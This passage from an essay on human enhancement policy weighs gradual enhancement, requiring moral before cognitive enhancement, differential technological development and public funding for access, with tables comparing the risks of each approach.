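Ten steps, at one per generation of 25 years, would take 250 years. Laws and customs would have much more time to adapt than under any other route to radical enhancement, so the proposal answers the worry about pace rather well. It does less for families who refuse. Brennan points out that each step would be moderate for the people alive at the time, but anyone whose ancestors had declined all ten would live among people six times as able. Small steps also allow values to drift, since each generation would approve only the next change. Very young children couldn't consent to enhancement, though the same is true of schooling.

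Both proposals depend on everyone keeping to the limits on enhancement. A country that allowed radical enhancement could get decades ahead of its rivals, and the boundary between moderate and radical enhancement is hard to define in a treaty because nobody agrees on how to measure it. Some limits are easier to enforce. Inspectors could detect ten rounds of embryo selection, or a computer centre running thousands of emulations, more easily than a memory drug slightly stronger than the rules allow.

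### Putting technologies in a safer order

Gordon and Ragonese would make moral enhancement a condition of cognitive enhancement for everyone except the researchers who develop it. They oppose forcing anyone to undergo moral enhancement because that violates bodily autonomy. They expect people who want a better memory to accept moral enhancement voluntarily to get it.

They also consider the risk that one of the first enhanced researchers could be wicked. They argue that a small group is unlikely to include someone who wants to destroy the world, because very few people do, and that psychological screening would reduce the chance further. They admit that the cognitive enhancement could also leak to the public before moral enhancement was ready, but they think doing without moral enhancement is riskier.

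The plan has two further weaknesses. First, it may not stay voluntary in practice. If employers came to expect enhanced memory, people would have to accept moral enhancement to keep their jobs, even if they disagreed with the regulators about what is moral. Second, the plan depends on people being unable to get the technology from other countries, and British patients have already found a way to use an American company's embryo rankings. Anyone who wanted cognitive enhancement without the moral kind could travel to a country that sold it separately, and those most determined to avoid moral enhancement would have the most reason to go.

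In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. The principle applies to all technology. Even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters. If a new weapon brings a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe until a defence removes it, the total risk depends on how long the defence takes to arrive after the weapon.

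| Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Total risk before the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | Year 30 | 18% |
| Year 10 | Year 20 | 10% |
| Year 20 | Year 30 | 10% |
| Year 20 | Year 20 | None |
| Year 0 | Year 20 | 18% |

In the last row, science as a whole moves ten years faster and the risk doesn't change, because it depends only on the gap between weapon and defence. This usefully corrects Persson and Savulescu's worry about scientific progress in general. Governments can also act on it without first settling whether people are good enough for modern technology. For example, they could fund vaccines that can be adapted quickly to new viruses, and require implants to have secure software and a reliable off switch before makers may sell models that write to the brain.

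It is hard to tell which technologies are protective. Research on how viruses spread helps both vaccine designers and attackers. A decoder that lets a paralysed man speak is also a step towards enhancing healthy people, and slowing it would hurt patients now to prevent a harm that may never come. Defences can be dangerous too, since mass surveillance might catch terrorists and then help a government crush its opponents. Speeding up defences is also easier than slowing dangerous technologies, because a single country can speed up a vaccine by paying for it, while slowing a technology usually requires rivals to cooperate.

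### Giving everyone access

These methods do little for people who want enhancement but can't afford it. Governments could pay for it, as many already pay for schools and vaccines. Israel, for example, funds IVF for women up to the age of 45 until they have two children, and has one of the highest rates of IVF use in the world. Governments could also shorten patents. If enhancements improved by 10% a year, the newest would be 1.6 times as good as those just coming off a five-year patent, but nearly seven times as good as those coming off a 20-year patent. Shorter patents would give companies less reason to invent enhancements, although public prizes could make up for some of the lost profit. Allen Buchanan has proposed an international institute that would use prizes and licensing to spread valuable inventions to poor countries.

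The cost of providing enhancements to everyone depends on how often people need a new version. If an enhancement cost $15,000, about as much as a cycle of IVF, and had to be replaced every five years, providing it to all 340 million Americans would cost about $1 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of what the United States spends on health care. Enhancements that people could download might cost almost nothing per person, so public provision looks much more feasible for them than for enhancements that require surgery.

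Wide access does the most good when an enhancement is valuable in itself, not just as a way to beat others. But wide access also makes life harder for people who refuse the enhancement. Employers can hardly insist on an implant when only 5% of applicants have one, but they might easily come to expect it once 95% do. A fair programme would need to protect people who refuse, for instance by requiring public services to remain usable without an implant.

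Persson and Savulescu's argument implies that the same programme could endanger everyone by increasing the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. More capable people could also build better defences, as Harris would point out, but building them would take time.

This conflict is less severe than it looks, because some enhancements would be more useful for doing harm than others. Longer life and resistance to disease would do little to help a terrorist, so governments could provide them to everyone at once. Governments could be slower to spread abilities that make weapons easier to design. General intelligence is the hard case, because people would use it for nearly everything, good and bad, and unequal access to it would do the most to create a ruling class.

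Even if everyone received an implant free of charge, one company might still control what the next update did. To prevent this, people would need rights over their implants, such as the right to refuse updates, switch suppliers and have independent experts inspect the software.

| Response | Danger to all | Danger to the unenhanced | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral bioenhancement | Addresses it, if it works on dangerous people and they take it | Could widen sympathy; could also rank citizens by moral worth | May worsen it, especially if compulsory or secret |
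| Teaching and institutions | Address it where organisations control access to weapons | Address it through rights and taxes | Address it while institutions still answer to people |
| AI advisers | Could correct hateful beliefs or encourage them | Little direct effect | May worsen it by giving developers influence over values |
| Stopping at moderate enhancement | Addresses part of it | Addresses it by limiting the gap | Addresses it only if rivals also stop |
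| Repeated moderate steps | Allow time for defences | May worsen it for families that keep refusing | Allow time for law, but also let values drift |
| Moral enhancement before cognitive | Addresses it, if nobody can evade the condition | May worsen it by enhancing a small group first | May worsen it by letting regulators define morality |
| Protective technologies first | Addresses it most directly | Little direct effect | Could help, unless the defences are tools of surveillance |
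| Wide access | May worsen it | Addresses it for those who want enhancement; adds pressure on those who don't | May worsen it if everyone depends on one supplier |

Some of these responses work better together. A government that wanted to give everyone cognitive enhancement could first pay for the vaccines and DNA screening that would make an attack less likely to succeed. It could start funding both now, well before there is an enhancement to distribute.
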